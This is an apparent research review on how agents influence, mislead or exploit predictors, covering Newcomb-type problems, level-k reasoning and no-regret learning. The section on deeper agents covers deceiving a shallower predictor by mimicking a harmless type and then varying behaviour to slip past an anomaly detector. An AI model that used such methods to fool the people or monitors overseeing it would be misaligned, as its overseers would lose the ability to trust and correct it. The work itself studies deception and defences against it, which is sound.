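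Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly perfect predictor, which in his view would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, someone deliberating can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one, and the simulated one's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If the agent considers both equally likely and wants the real participant to get the money, one-boxing has a 1/2 chance of gaining $1,000,000 and a 1/2 chance of costing $1,000. Even a causal reasoner should then one-box. If Neal is right, a causal reasoner would have a reason to use its influence over a predictor that runs its source code, provided it can't tell the simulation from the real interaction.

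In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory a policy-maker should promote to make people richest on average. The answer depends on Δ, the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if people follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory does better only if Δ is less than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is usually 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age and sex, Δ is zero and two-boxers do better. If it detects signs of how people reason, perhaps from body language or brain activity, Δ may be far above 0.001.

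For both Neal and Sjölander, the answer depends on whether the forecast responds to the agent's way of deciding. But Sjölander compares ways of deciding that one could promote before the forecast. A two-boxer can accept the result and still say that an agent facing a full box should take both boxes.

### What people and learning algorithms do

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested Newcomb's problem in four studies with 1,305 people. In the versions with real money, box A held $1 and box B held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that box B held $3 only if it had predicted one-boxing. Others read that a random device had determined what was in box B.

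In the first study, 41 of 100 people in the AI group one-boxed, compared with 26 of 100 in the random group. In the second, 45% of people who were only told about the AI one-boxed and 42% of those who also exchanged messages with it did, compared with 15.3% for both random groups. Across the two studies, the odds of one-boxing (the number who did it divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

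Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That is probably too high, since 15% to 26% gave up the dollar even when the box was filled at random. Naito and Shirado estimate that participants lost 10.7% to 42.9% of their earnings. This range fits about 43% of people each giving up $1, when the most they could earn was $4 with box B full or $1 with it empty.

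Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy make the result more puzzling. They averaged about 62%, but with prizes of $1 and $3, the expected-value argument favours one-boxing only if accuracy is above 2/3. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 for one-boxing and $2.14 for two-boxing. Some participants may have given estimates above 2/3, but one-boxers' estimates didn't differ significantly from two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their choice as independent of the prediction. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time.

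The effect also appeared with human predictors. In a third study, which used hypothetical situations such as a job interview, people chose the equivalent of one-boxing 26.7% of the time when an AI had made a prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had. In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. One group faced an AI that always predicted two-boxing, so one-boxing paid nothing. One-boxing became less common in this group, but 30.6% still did it in the last round.

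These participants had no influence over the AI, because it made no real predictions. Like the old file in the commitment game, the contents of box B did not depend on what they chose, so one-boxing cost them a dollar. The experiment does suggest that many people act as if a past forecast depended on their choice, so they might be willing to use their influence over a predictor that really tracked them. It doesn't show that they would use it against a predictor with interests of its own, because Naito and Shirado deliberately left out strategic interaction.

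Some learning algorithms tend towards two-boxing. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates each action's reward from experience and favours the action with the highest estimate. Oesterheld, Skalse and their co-authors prove that such a learner can settle on a policy only if every action it takes is optimal given that policy. One-boxing doesn't meet this condition, because if the predictor expects the learner to one-box and fills box B, an occasional experiment with two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The learner therefore comes to favour two-boxing.

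Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a similar problem in *Embedded Agency* for an agent that sometimes tries actions at random. The agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may fail to foresee a single random theft, or may excuse it as an anomaly, so the agent can learn that stealing pays. But an agent whose policy was to steal wouldn't get the job. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a learner that is uncertain about its own policy and considers the possibility that other agents decide the same way. Such a learner has reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

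### Binding oneself before the forecast

A causal reasoner can get the same influence by binding itself before the predictor makes its forecast. Its action then affects what the predictor will see, so it would accept a device that forced it to one-box. A predictor that announces its plans in advance therefore can't assume that causal reasoners won't influence its forecast.

A causal reasoner sees no reason to bind itself once the predictor has the information it needs. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a researcher who has stolen a copy of the original source code of an AI that trades stocks. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident that the AI will pay. After the theft, the AI gets a chance to modify itself so that it never pays. It would do best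 to modify itself, because the researcher would predict this from the original code and not release the virus. But a causal reasoner believes that nothing it does now can affect the researcher's copy, so it expects the modification only to increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, depending on its beliefs about the copy, it might even pay $49 million to avoid being modified.

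A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how an agent's disposition can matter to both sides. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares value the agent's life at $1,000,000. An agent that will pay loses $10,990 on average, which includes the 1% chance that the driver misjudges it and leaves it to die. An agent that won't pay loses $990,000 on average. The driver also gains by giving a ride to an agent that will pay, as long as the ride costs her less than $1,000.

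Once the agent has reached the city, paying does it no good, so a causal reasoner keeps the money. An evidential reasoner also keeps it, because it already knows it is safe and paying would only be evidence that it has less money. The driver foresees this and leaves both of them in the desert. A functional reasoner pays, because it considers what would have happened if its procedure had led it to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as choosing a policy, meaning that the agent picks the best plan for everything it might observe and then follows it. Updateless decision theory works the same way.

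| How the agent reasons | Newcomb's problem | Parfit's hitchhiker | Hitchhiker, if it can bind itself before the driver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally | Takes both boxes | Doesn't pay | Binds itself to pay |
| Evidentially | Takes only box B | Doesn't pay | Binds itself to pay |
| Functionally | Takes only box B | Pays | Pays anyway |

An evidential reasoner thus tries to influence a forecast only while it doesn't know the result. Choosing a policy avoids this limit, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise, whereas a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

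The same disposition can protect an agent from blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential reasoners pay once the program is running, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so they get blackmailed. A functional reasoner refuses even then, so an accurate blackmailer never starts the program and loses the chance to collect $1,000.

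Refusing is worthwhile only if the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demand. At 0.11% it costs $1,100, so the agent should pay. Refusing also gives no protection against a blackmailer who sends threats whatever she predicts, and if she can commit to doing so, she and the agent can end up racing to commit first.

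### When the predictor is hostile

Sometimes the agent can influence the predictor's action, but all the actions it can bring about are bad for the agent. In a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death has an appointment with him. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. The man controls where Death goes, but he can't escape because Death always goes where he does. A functional reasoner accepts that he can't escape, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

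A causal reasoner can't settle on a plan, because if it expects to stay, it concludes that Death will be in Damascus and that it should flee, and if it expects to flee, it concludes that it should stay. One proposed solution is for the agent to become uncertain about its own choice. Let s be the probability it assigns to staying, which is also the probability that Death is in Damascus. If the agent treats Death's location as fixed, staying is worth (1 − s) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000. At s = 0.5005, each option seems to be worth $499,500, even though the agent will die wherever it goes.

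Suppose the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose result even Death can't predict. With the coin, Death can only guess, and the agent has a 50% chance of survival. A functional reasoner buys the coin, since otherwise it is certain to die. A causal reasoner turns it down because it calculates that it already has about a 50% chance without it.

An agent facing a hostile predictor therefore wants its action to be unpredictable. If Death knows how likely the agent is to stay but not what it will do, Death goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be. The agent then survives only if it makes its less likely choice, which has a probability of at most 1/2.

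Randomising can also let an agent exploit a predictor that isn't hostile. Suppose Newcomb's predictor can foresee only the probability that the agent one-boxes, and fills box B whenever that probability is above 50%. An agent that one-boxes 51% of the time then gets $1,000,490 on average, slightly more than an agent that always one-boxes. Nozick ruled this out by having the predictor leave the box empty if the agent randomises. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated and cites an alternative in which the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent one-boxes. Each percentage point of two-boxing then gains the agent $10 on average and costs it $10,000.

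### When the predictor reveals its forecast

A predictor that tells the agent its forecast may be able to influence the agent in turn. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the agent would fulfill either of two forecasts after hearing it, the predictor can announce the one it prefers and still be accurate. But the agent chooses how it responds to announcements, which limits what the predictor can truthfully say.

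In the commitment game, an agent that hears the forecast before acting can respond in four ways:

| Agent's response to the announcement | Accurate announcements | Predictor's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what it hears | L or R | 2, by announcing L | 1 |
| Always plays L | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always plays R | R | 1 | 2 |
| Does the opposite | None | – | – |

An agent that always does what the predictor announces gives up its influence over the prediction. It keeps that influence if it would play R even after hearing "L", although the predictor would then never announce "L". A causal reasoner always plays L, because L gives it a better outcome after either announcement. If the agent does the opposite of what it hears, the predictor must either make no announcement or be wrong.

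A predictor can exploit an agent just by choosing what to tell it. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading AI faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher learns whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the AI would pay him $100 million after receiving a certain message. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't. An evidential reasoner that gets the message pays, because paying would mean there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. On average this agent loses $100.2 million, while an agent that refuses loses $0.6 million.

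### When the agent can predict the predictor

An agent may also be able to work out the prediction for itself. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is a simple program that reasons about the agent in general terms, and the agent has enough computing power to run the program before choosing. If the agent finds that the program will fill box B, it seems to have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The program can anticipate this without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves the box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't run the program might have one-boxed and received the million. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* traces this "agent simulates predictor" problem to Gary Drescher and describes it as one in which more computing power appears to leave an agent worse off.

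The agent could avoid the loss by adopting a policy of one-boxing regardless of what its simulation shows, if the predictor can recognise that policy. But it would have to choose the policy without being swayed by what it can calculate about the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of reasoning logical updatelessness and list it among the open problems of decision theory.

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a related game by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a powerful AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human, who knows only that the AI is an excellent predictor, writes 9. The AI simulates the human, predicts the 9 and writes 1.

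The human led the game without being able to simulate the AI, knowing only that it would predict the 9 and choose its best response. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses a smaller version in which the players effectively choose between 1 and 2, and the total can't exceed 3. Choosing 2 gives the human more on average if the AI predicts the choice correctly more than half the time. Commenters on that post noted that the game resembles Chicken.

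The AI would do better if it were known to write 5 no matter what it predicted, because the human's best response would then be 5. This works only if the human's reasoning is detailed enough to take the AI's policy into account. If the human has settled on 9 because of a rumour about the AI's powers, the AI gets nothing by writing 5, instead of the $1 it would get by giving in.

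## What happens when each side can model the other only to a limited depth?

In Slepnev's game, the human writes 9 after thinking about how the AI will think about the human. Either side could reason a step further, but real reasoners stop at some depth. In the games so far, any errors in the forecast were random, but a predictor of limited depth makes systematic errors, which an agent that reasons one step further can predict.

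### Levels of reasoning

Economists study depth of reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If people pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33.3. But if everyone works that out, the best guess is 22.2.

Level-k reasoning is a model of behaviour in which players reason about each other only to a limited depth. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. A player at any higher level best-responds to the others, assuming they are exactly one level below it.

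| Level | Average guess it expects from others | Own guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |

A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches the game's Nash equilibrium of 0 as k grows. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) inverts this formula to calculate a player's level from their guess.

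People usually reason only a few levels deep. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) reports that the most common guesses in human experiments range from around 33 (level 1) to 22 (level 2), while expert game theorists guess closer to 0. In experiments designed to separate the levels, people reach a depth of about four at most, according to *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026).

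A player does best by reasoning exactly one level above the others, so the deepest reasoner doesn't necessarily win. In a large group of level-1 players, the winning guess is 22.2, so a level-2 player beats an expert who guesses 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mix of lower levels. For example, a level-2 player who thinks that half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and guesses 27.8.

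A level-2 predictor therefore forecasts level-1 players correctly, but it expects 33.3 from another level-2 player, who will guess 22.2. The error is always in the same direction, so a deeper agent can plan for it.

### How a deeper agent misleads its predictor

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of exploitation in a repeated bargaining game, using a framework called an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. In this framework, an agent plans under uncertainty about the world and about the other agent's type, meaning the other's preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, so the models nest inside one another, and the number of layers is called the depth of mentalising.

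At depth −1, an agent reacts to events without modelling anyone, like a level-0 player. At depth 0, it assumes the other agent is at depth −1 and tries to infer the other agent's preferences. At depth 1, it assumes the other agent is at depth 0, so it also tracks what the other agent has inferred so far.

In the iterated ultimatum game, a sender receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is the predictor and the sender is the predicted agent.

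The receiver is at depth 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are threshold senders, one wanting to keep at least 0.1 of the money and the other at least 0.5. Both start with offers near zero and raise them after a refusal. A receiver that recognises a threshold sender refuses low offers until the sender won't go any higher. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's answer, so the receiver gains nothing by refusing and accepts any offer.

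After each offer, the receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(type | all offers so far) ∝ P(latest offer | type) × P(type | earlier offers).

A threshold sender at depth 1 can run the same calculation. It sees that it would do best if the receiver took it for a random sender, and it proceeds as follows:

1. It opens with a fairly high offer. Suppose the offer is 0.5, which a random sender makes 1 time in 11, and suppose a genuine threshold sender would open with it only 1% of the time. If the receiver began by considering all three types equally likely, it now gives the random type a probability of about 82%.
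2. The receiver stops refusing offers, since it thinks refusals have no effect.
3. The sender cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other, so low offers don't rule that type out.

Through all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver continued to believe that the sender was random. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5.

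The first offer is real money, so the sender influences the receiver's forecast through what it actually does. The offer is still deceptive because it misrepresents how the sender will behave later. For the deception to work, the sender must imitate a type that the receiver considers possible and treats better than the sender's own type. The receiver manipulates a shallower opponent too, when it refuses low offers from a sender at depth −1.

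*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, adds another layer in a zero-sum game. A coin toss selects one of two payoff tables for all 12 rounds. The agent picks a row and may know which table applies. The predictor picks a column and has to infer the table from the agent's choices, because neither side sees its payoffs until the end. Each table lists the agent's gains, which are also the predictor's losses.

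| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table 1, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Table 2, top row** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies and the agent knows it. At depth −1, the agent assumes that the predictor picks columns at random. The top row then averages 2 and the bottom row 2/3, so the agent plays top. A depth-0 predictor infers table 1 from that choice, plays middle and loses nothing.

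A depth-1 agent first plays the bottom row, as a simple agent would if table 2 applied. This fools the predictor into playing left, a move that loses it 4 in table 1 but would have lost it nothing in table 2. The gap between the two sides' payoffs averaged 7 points.

A depth-2 predictor expects this bluff. It treats the bottom row as a sign of table 1, plays right and gains 2. Now the agent can't see what the predictor is doing, because it thinks it faces a depth-0 predictor. It attributes the unexpected column to random error and keeps losing.

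### Why a shallow predictor cannot represent a deeper agent

A predictor using Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the types it already considers. The receiver considers three types of sender, none of which plans around the receiver's beliefs. More evidence doesn't help, because it only makes the receiver more confident in choosing among those three wrong types.

The missing type is hard to add because the depth-1 sender's plan includes a complete model of the receiver. To represent that sender, the receiver would need a model of itself inside its model of the sender, and that inner copy would also have to include the new type, and so on without end. Alon and colleagues relate this regress to the logical paradoxes of self-reference and regard it as a limit of every framework in which agents model each other recursively.

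Giving the receiver two more layers would let it see through a depth-1 sender, but a depth-3 sender could then exploit it in the same way. Nash equilibrium avoids this regress, but Alon and colleagues point out that it assumes common knowledge, which amounts to unlimited depth.

### Detecting what the predictor cannot explain

A predictor may still notice that none of its models fits. The defence proposed by Alon and colleagues applies two tests to every type on the receiver's list:

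- **Are the offers typical of this type?** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from the type and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. A sequence with many repeated offers compresses more than a varied one. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails.
- **Is the income typical?** The receiver also simulates how much it would have earned from this type by now. If its actual total is too far from the simulated totals, the type fails.

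If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If no types remain, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a policy that lowers an exploiter's payoff. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every further offer, which leaves both sides with nothing.

This threat works because the sender can predict the receiver. A depth-1 sender foresees that obvious exploitation will end its income, so it has a reason to offer more. Being predicted gives the receiver influence over the sender, even though the receiver can't understand the sender. The threat would not deter a sender too shallow to foresee it.

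In the zero-sum game, the alternative policy is to choose the row with the best worst case. In table 1, that is the top row, which never gives the agent less than 0. Once the depth-1 agent detects that the predictor is behaving strangely, it switches to this row. The depth-2 predictor's best response is then the middle column, and both sides get 0.

In the ultimatum game, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's by more than 40% in the main simulations, but the receiver didn't always earn more. Without the defence, it got about 0.1 per round from a deceptive sender. Against a sender with a threshold of 0.1, most settings of the two tests increased this amount and the best ones doubled it, but some cut it by more than half. Against a sender with a threshold of 0.5, only the most lenient setting helped. At stricter settings, the receiver soon began refusing every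 offer, so the split became more equal mainly because the sender lost income too.

False alarms are also common. When the sender was random, even lenient tests reduced the receiver's income from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round. The probability of wrongly ending the interaction was below one-half at the most lenient setting and close to 1 at strict ones. Even an unexpectedly generous sender can trigger the income test. No single setting worked best against all three kinds of sender.

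Alon and colleagues concede a more basic weakness in the defence, since a deeper agent can model the detector too. In their simulations, the sender with the lower threshold could predict when the detector would go off, so it kept pretending to be random but varied its offers enough to pass the compression test and offered enough to keep the receiver's total plausible. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The detector still limits the damage, because a sender that imitated a random one perfectly would have to be just as generous. But it can't protect the receiver from a sender that behaves well until the last round. Alon and colleagues expect the defence to work against more complex deception by senders at depth 2 or above, but they haven't tested this.

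### When many agents face one predictor

The depth-1 sender gains because its own offers change what the receiver believes. A single user of a large platform has almost no such effect. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies whether deeper reasoning helps in that case.

In one model, a platform trains a predictive model on its users' data, the users alter their data to get better results, and the platform retrains on the altered data, after which the cycle repeats. Level-0 users leave their data alone. Level-1 users choose the data that will do best under the current model. Level-2 users assume everyone else is at level 1, predict the retrained model, and choose the data that will do best under it. A level-1 job applicant might add the keywords that a screening system currently favours, while a level-2 applicant might avoid them, expecting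 them to become too common to count for much.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a single stable model, at which further retraining changes nothing. The distance to that model shrinks in each cycle to at most

α₁c + α₂c² + α₃c³ + …

of its previous value. Here αₖ is the share of users at level k. The number c is larger when users' data respond more strongly to changes in the model, and it has to be below 1 for the result to hold.

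Deeper reasoning speeds up convergence because higher powers of c are smaller. If c is 0.5, for example, five cycles reduce the distance to at most 3.1% of its original value when everyone is at level 1, 0.7% when half are at level 1 and half at level 2, and 0.1% when everyone is at level 2. Zhu and colleagues simulated credit scoring with applicants who could change three features, such as the number of open credit lines, and found that the model also settled faster when more applicants were at level 2.

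The stable model is the same at every depth, and so is the users' average payoff. Once the model is stable, retraining reproduces it, so a level-2 user who anticipates the retrained model makes the same choice as a level-1 user. Deeper reasoning lets individuals anticipate the platform's next model but not change it, and any gain from outsmarting other users is temporary.

Users can become the Stackelberg leader if they agree on how to alter their data, knowing that the platform will train on the result. Suppose the platform predicts a number that users report about themselves, the true average is 40, and the users would like the prediction to be 50. A single user who reports 50 has no noticeable effect, so selfish users might as well report truthfully. But if everyone reports 50, the platform learns to predict 50. Zhu and colleagues show that the gain from coordinating can be arbitrarily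 large in cases like this.

Coordination helps the users here because the platform wants to match the reports and the users care only about the prediction. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, users gain nothing by coordinating, because they lose as much from steering the model as they gain. They also gain nothing when the interests coincide, since selfish choices are then already best for the group, or when the interests are unrelated.

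Larger groups don't always do better either. In the credit-scoring simulation with opposed interests, members did best when the group was very small, because the model hardly changed in response to them. In another simulation, the users wanted to move the model to a particular target, and a strategy designed for 30% participation overshot the target when more people joined. These results assume that users know the platform's objective and the whole population's data, which real users would have to estimate.

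### How deeply do language models reason about opponents?

Kim had 28 language models play the two-thirds game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". Twenty-one models adjusted their guesses to the description, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Some older models did not adjust. GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 22, which match levels 0, 1 and 2.

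Kim interprets this as a form of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models predict deeper reasoning from AIs than from people. The game is also so well known that a model could reproduce 0 as the textbook answer without doing the reasoning. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) similarly objects that other tests of strategic reasoning in language models don't isolate the mechanism behind a model's choices.

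Zhang and Sarkar designed a stricter test. They note that in many games, a player's move doesn't show how deeply the player is reasoning. In Slepnev's game, for example, the best response to 9 is 1 and the best response to 1 is 9, so a player who writes 9 could be at level 0 or level 2. Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which almost every level up to 10 leads to a different action. They also changed the payoffs of familiar games so that the published solutions no longer worked.

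In one of these games, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive what they request. A player also gets a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B played against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the models read a description of how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, they saw only 30 of the opponent's past actions, which included some random variation. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action, from the least to the most accurate model. The results for past actions are from the version with the least random variation.

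| Game | Opponent's depth described | Only past actions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claims on a shared total | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Three of the models were usually right when they knew the opponent's depth, even at depths well beyond what people reach. Sonnet 4.6 was the least accurate in every game, mainly because it stopped one level too early when the task required more than four levels. It calculated each step correctly but miscounted the steps. Against a level-4 opponent, who requests 62, the right answer is 60, which earns 84 with the bonus. Stopping one level short means requesting 62 and earning only 62.

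Working out an opponent's depth from its behaviour was much harder in three of the four games. Models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, was right 21% of the time when it mentioned this and 10% when it didn't, but the written reasoning may not have caused the difference. The past actions also came from opponents that didn't try to disguise how they reasoned, unlike the sender in the ultimatum game.

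## How can an agent steer a predictor that learns from its behaviour?

The language models in Zhang and Sarkar's tests often struggled to infer an opponent's depth of reasoning from its past actions. Many real predictors have only past actions to learn from. A spam filter, for example, can't observe a spammer's plans, so it relies on past emails and adjusts as they accumulate. An agent that knows this can choose an action to influence later predictions, even if a different action would give it a better immediate result. How much it gains depends on how the predictor learns.

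### Measuring how well a predictor learns

Suppose the two sides play the same game for T rounds. In round t, the predictor plays aₜ, the agent plays bₜ and the predictor earns u(aₜ, bₜ). It then sees what the agent did. The predictor's external regret is the extra amount it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round:

External regret = max_a Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

A no-regret algorithm keeps this sum growing more slowly than T whatever the agent does, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

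Swap regret sets a higher standard. It asks what the predictor would have gained by revising each action separately, for example by replacing every Right with Middle and leaving its other choices alone:

Swap regret = max_π Σₜ [u(π(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

Here π is any rule that gives a replacement for each action. These rules include those that replace every action with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

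A predictor can achieve low external regret with a simple algorithm called exponential weights. The algorithm gives each action a weight that grows by a constant factor for every unit of payoff the action would have yielded so far, then picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, the algorithm's expected regret per round over T rounds is at most 2h√(ln k / T). The randomness is essential because an opponent that can work out the predictor's next action may be able to give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, which leaves a regret of at least 1/2 per round.

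### Leading a predictor by being consistent

The simplest way to steer a no-regret predictor is to play the same leader's strategy in every round. In the commitment game, the agent wants the predictor to play U, which is a best response as long as the agent plays L at most a third of the time. If the agent plays L with probability 30% in every round, the predictor earns 0.7 on average from U and 0.6 from D. It earns 0.1 less on average each time it plays D, so a predictor with little regret can't play D often.

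After a million rounds, Hartline's regret bound for exponential weights is about 0.0033 per round in this game, so the predictor has played D at most 3.3% of the time. The agent averages 2.3 when the predictor plays U and 0.3 when it plays D, so the agent's overall average is at least 2.23. That is close to its Stackelberg value of 7/3 and more than twice its ordinary equilibrium payoff of 1.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this works against every no-regret algorithm. The agent can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value V per round, provided that the predictor has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. By playing L slightly less than a third of the time, the agent slightly lowers its own payoff but makes the response it wants strictly better for the predictor than the alternatives.

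The agent needs to know the predictor's payoffs, or find them out by experiment, but it doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the predictor uses. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that an agent can learn its best strategy as leader by playing against any no-regret predictor, although this may take exponentially many rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that V is also the most the agent can get in zero-sum games and in games where the predictor has only two actions, such as the commitment game. With two actions, the only swap that external regret doesn't already cover is exchanging U and D everywhere. The gain from that exchange equals the gain from always playing U plus the gain from always playing D. If neither gain grows in proportion to T, their sum doesn't either.

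### Exploiting stale data

Deng and colleagues use the game below to show that a predictor with three actions can have no external regret and still lose badly to an agent that changes its behaviour at the right time. The agent now picks the row, and the predictor's payoff still comes first. The 0.02 stands for a small positive number that, in their proof, depends on the learning algorithm.

| | Predictor plays Left | Predictor plays Middle | Predictor plays Right |
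|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Up** | 0.02, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Agent plays Down** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The agent's best outcome is Down and Right, where it gets 2, but it can't achieve this by committing to a fixed strategy. If it plays Down more than half the time, the predictor's best response is Middle and the agent gets −2. If it plays Down with probability d of at most 1/2, the predictor plays Left or Right. Left gives the agent 0 and Right gives it 4d − 2, which is never above 0. The agent's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

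Now suppose the predictor always plays whichever action would have earned the most so far, starting with Left. The agent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The table shows how much each of the predictor's actions would have earned in total.

| | Left | Middle | Right | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After round 500** | 10 | −500 | 0 | The agent switches to Down |
| **After round 510** | 0 | −490 | 0 | The predictor switches to Right |
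| **After round 1,000** | −490 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

From round 511 on, Middle would earn the predictor 1 in every round, but its total still includes the losses it would have made in the first half, so it catches up with Right only when the game is over. The agent earns nothing in the first 510 rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 490, an average of 0.98 per round.

The predictor has no external regret. It earned 10 in the first 500 rounds, lost 10 in the next 10 rounds and broke even after that, for a total of 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned it 0. But its swap regret is 490, because it could have gained 1 in each of 490 rounds by replacing Right with Middle.

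Exponential weights changes its choices more gradually than this simplified predictor, but over a long game it behaves much the same. So do other "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely play an action whose total has fallen far behind. Deng and colleagues prove that the agent's average approaches 1 per round against any of these algorithms. The idea came from research on auctions. Hartline recounts that a seller facing a buyer who bids with a mean-based algorithm can extract the buyer's entire surplus, more than an ordinary monopolist would earn.

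The best plan is not always as easy to find as this one. A mean-based predictor is, to the agent, a set of running totals to push up or down, and the best plan is a path through the possible totals. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come within a small fixed loss per round of the best plan in every game. This holds for a wide class of mean-based predictors, even if the agent knows the learning rule exactly and can randomise. But this worst-case result doesn't protect a predictor from simple plans such as playing Up and then Down.

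### How separate records protect the predictor

A predictor with no swap regret avoids this trap because it in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches from Left to Right, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right. The agent plays Down in all of them, so Middle would have earned the predictor 1 each time. The predictor soon switches to Middle, and the agent gets −2 as long as it keeps playing Down.

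Hartline explains a standard way to build such a predictor, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour:

1. The predictor runs one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each of its actions. The copy assigned to Right, for example, suggests what to play instead of Right.
2. In each round, the predictor finds probabilities that the copies' suggestions leave unchanged. If it hands the decision to each copy with the probability of that copy's action, each action comes out with the same probability as before.
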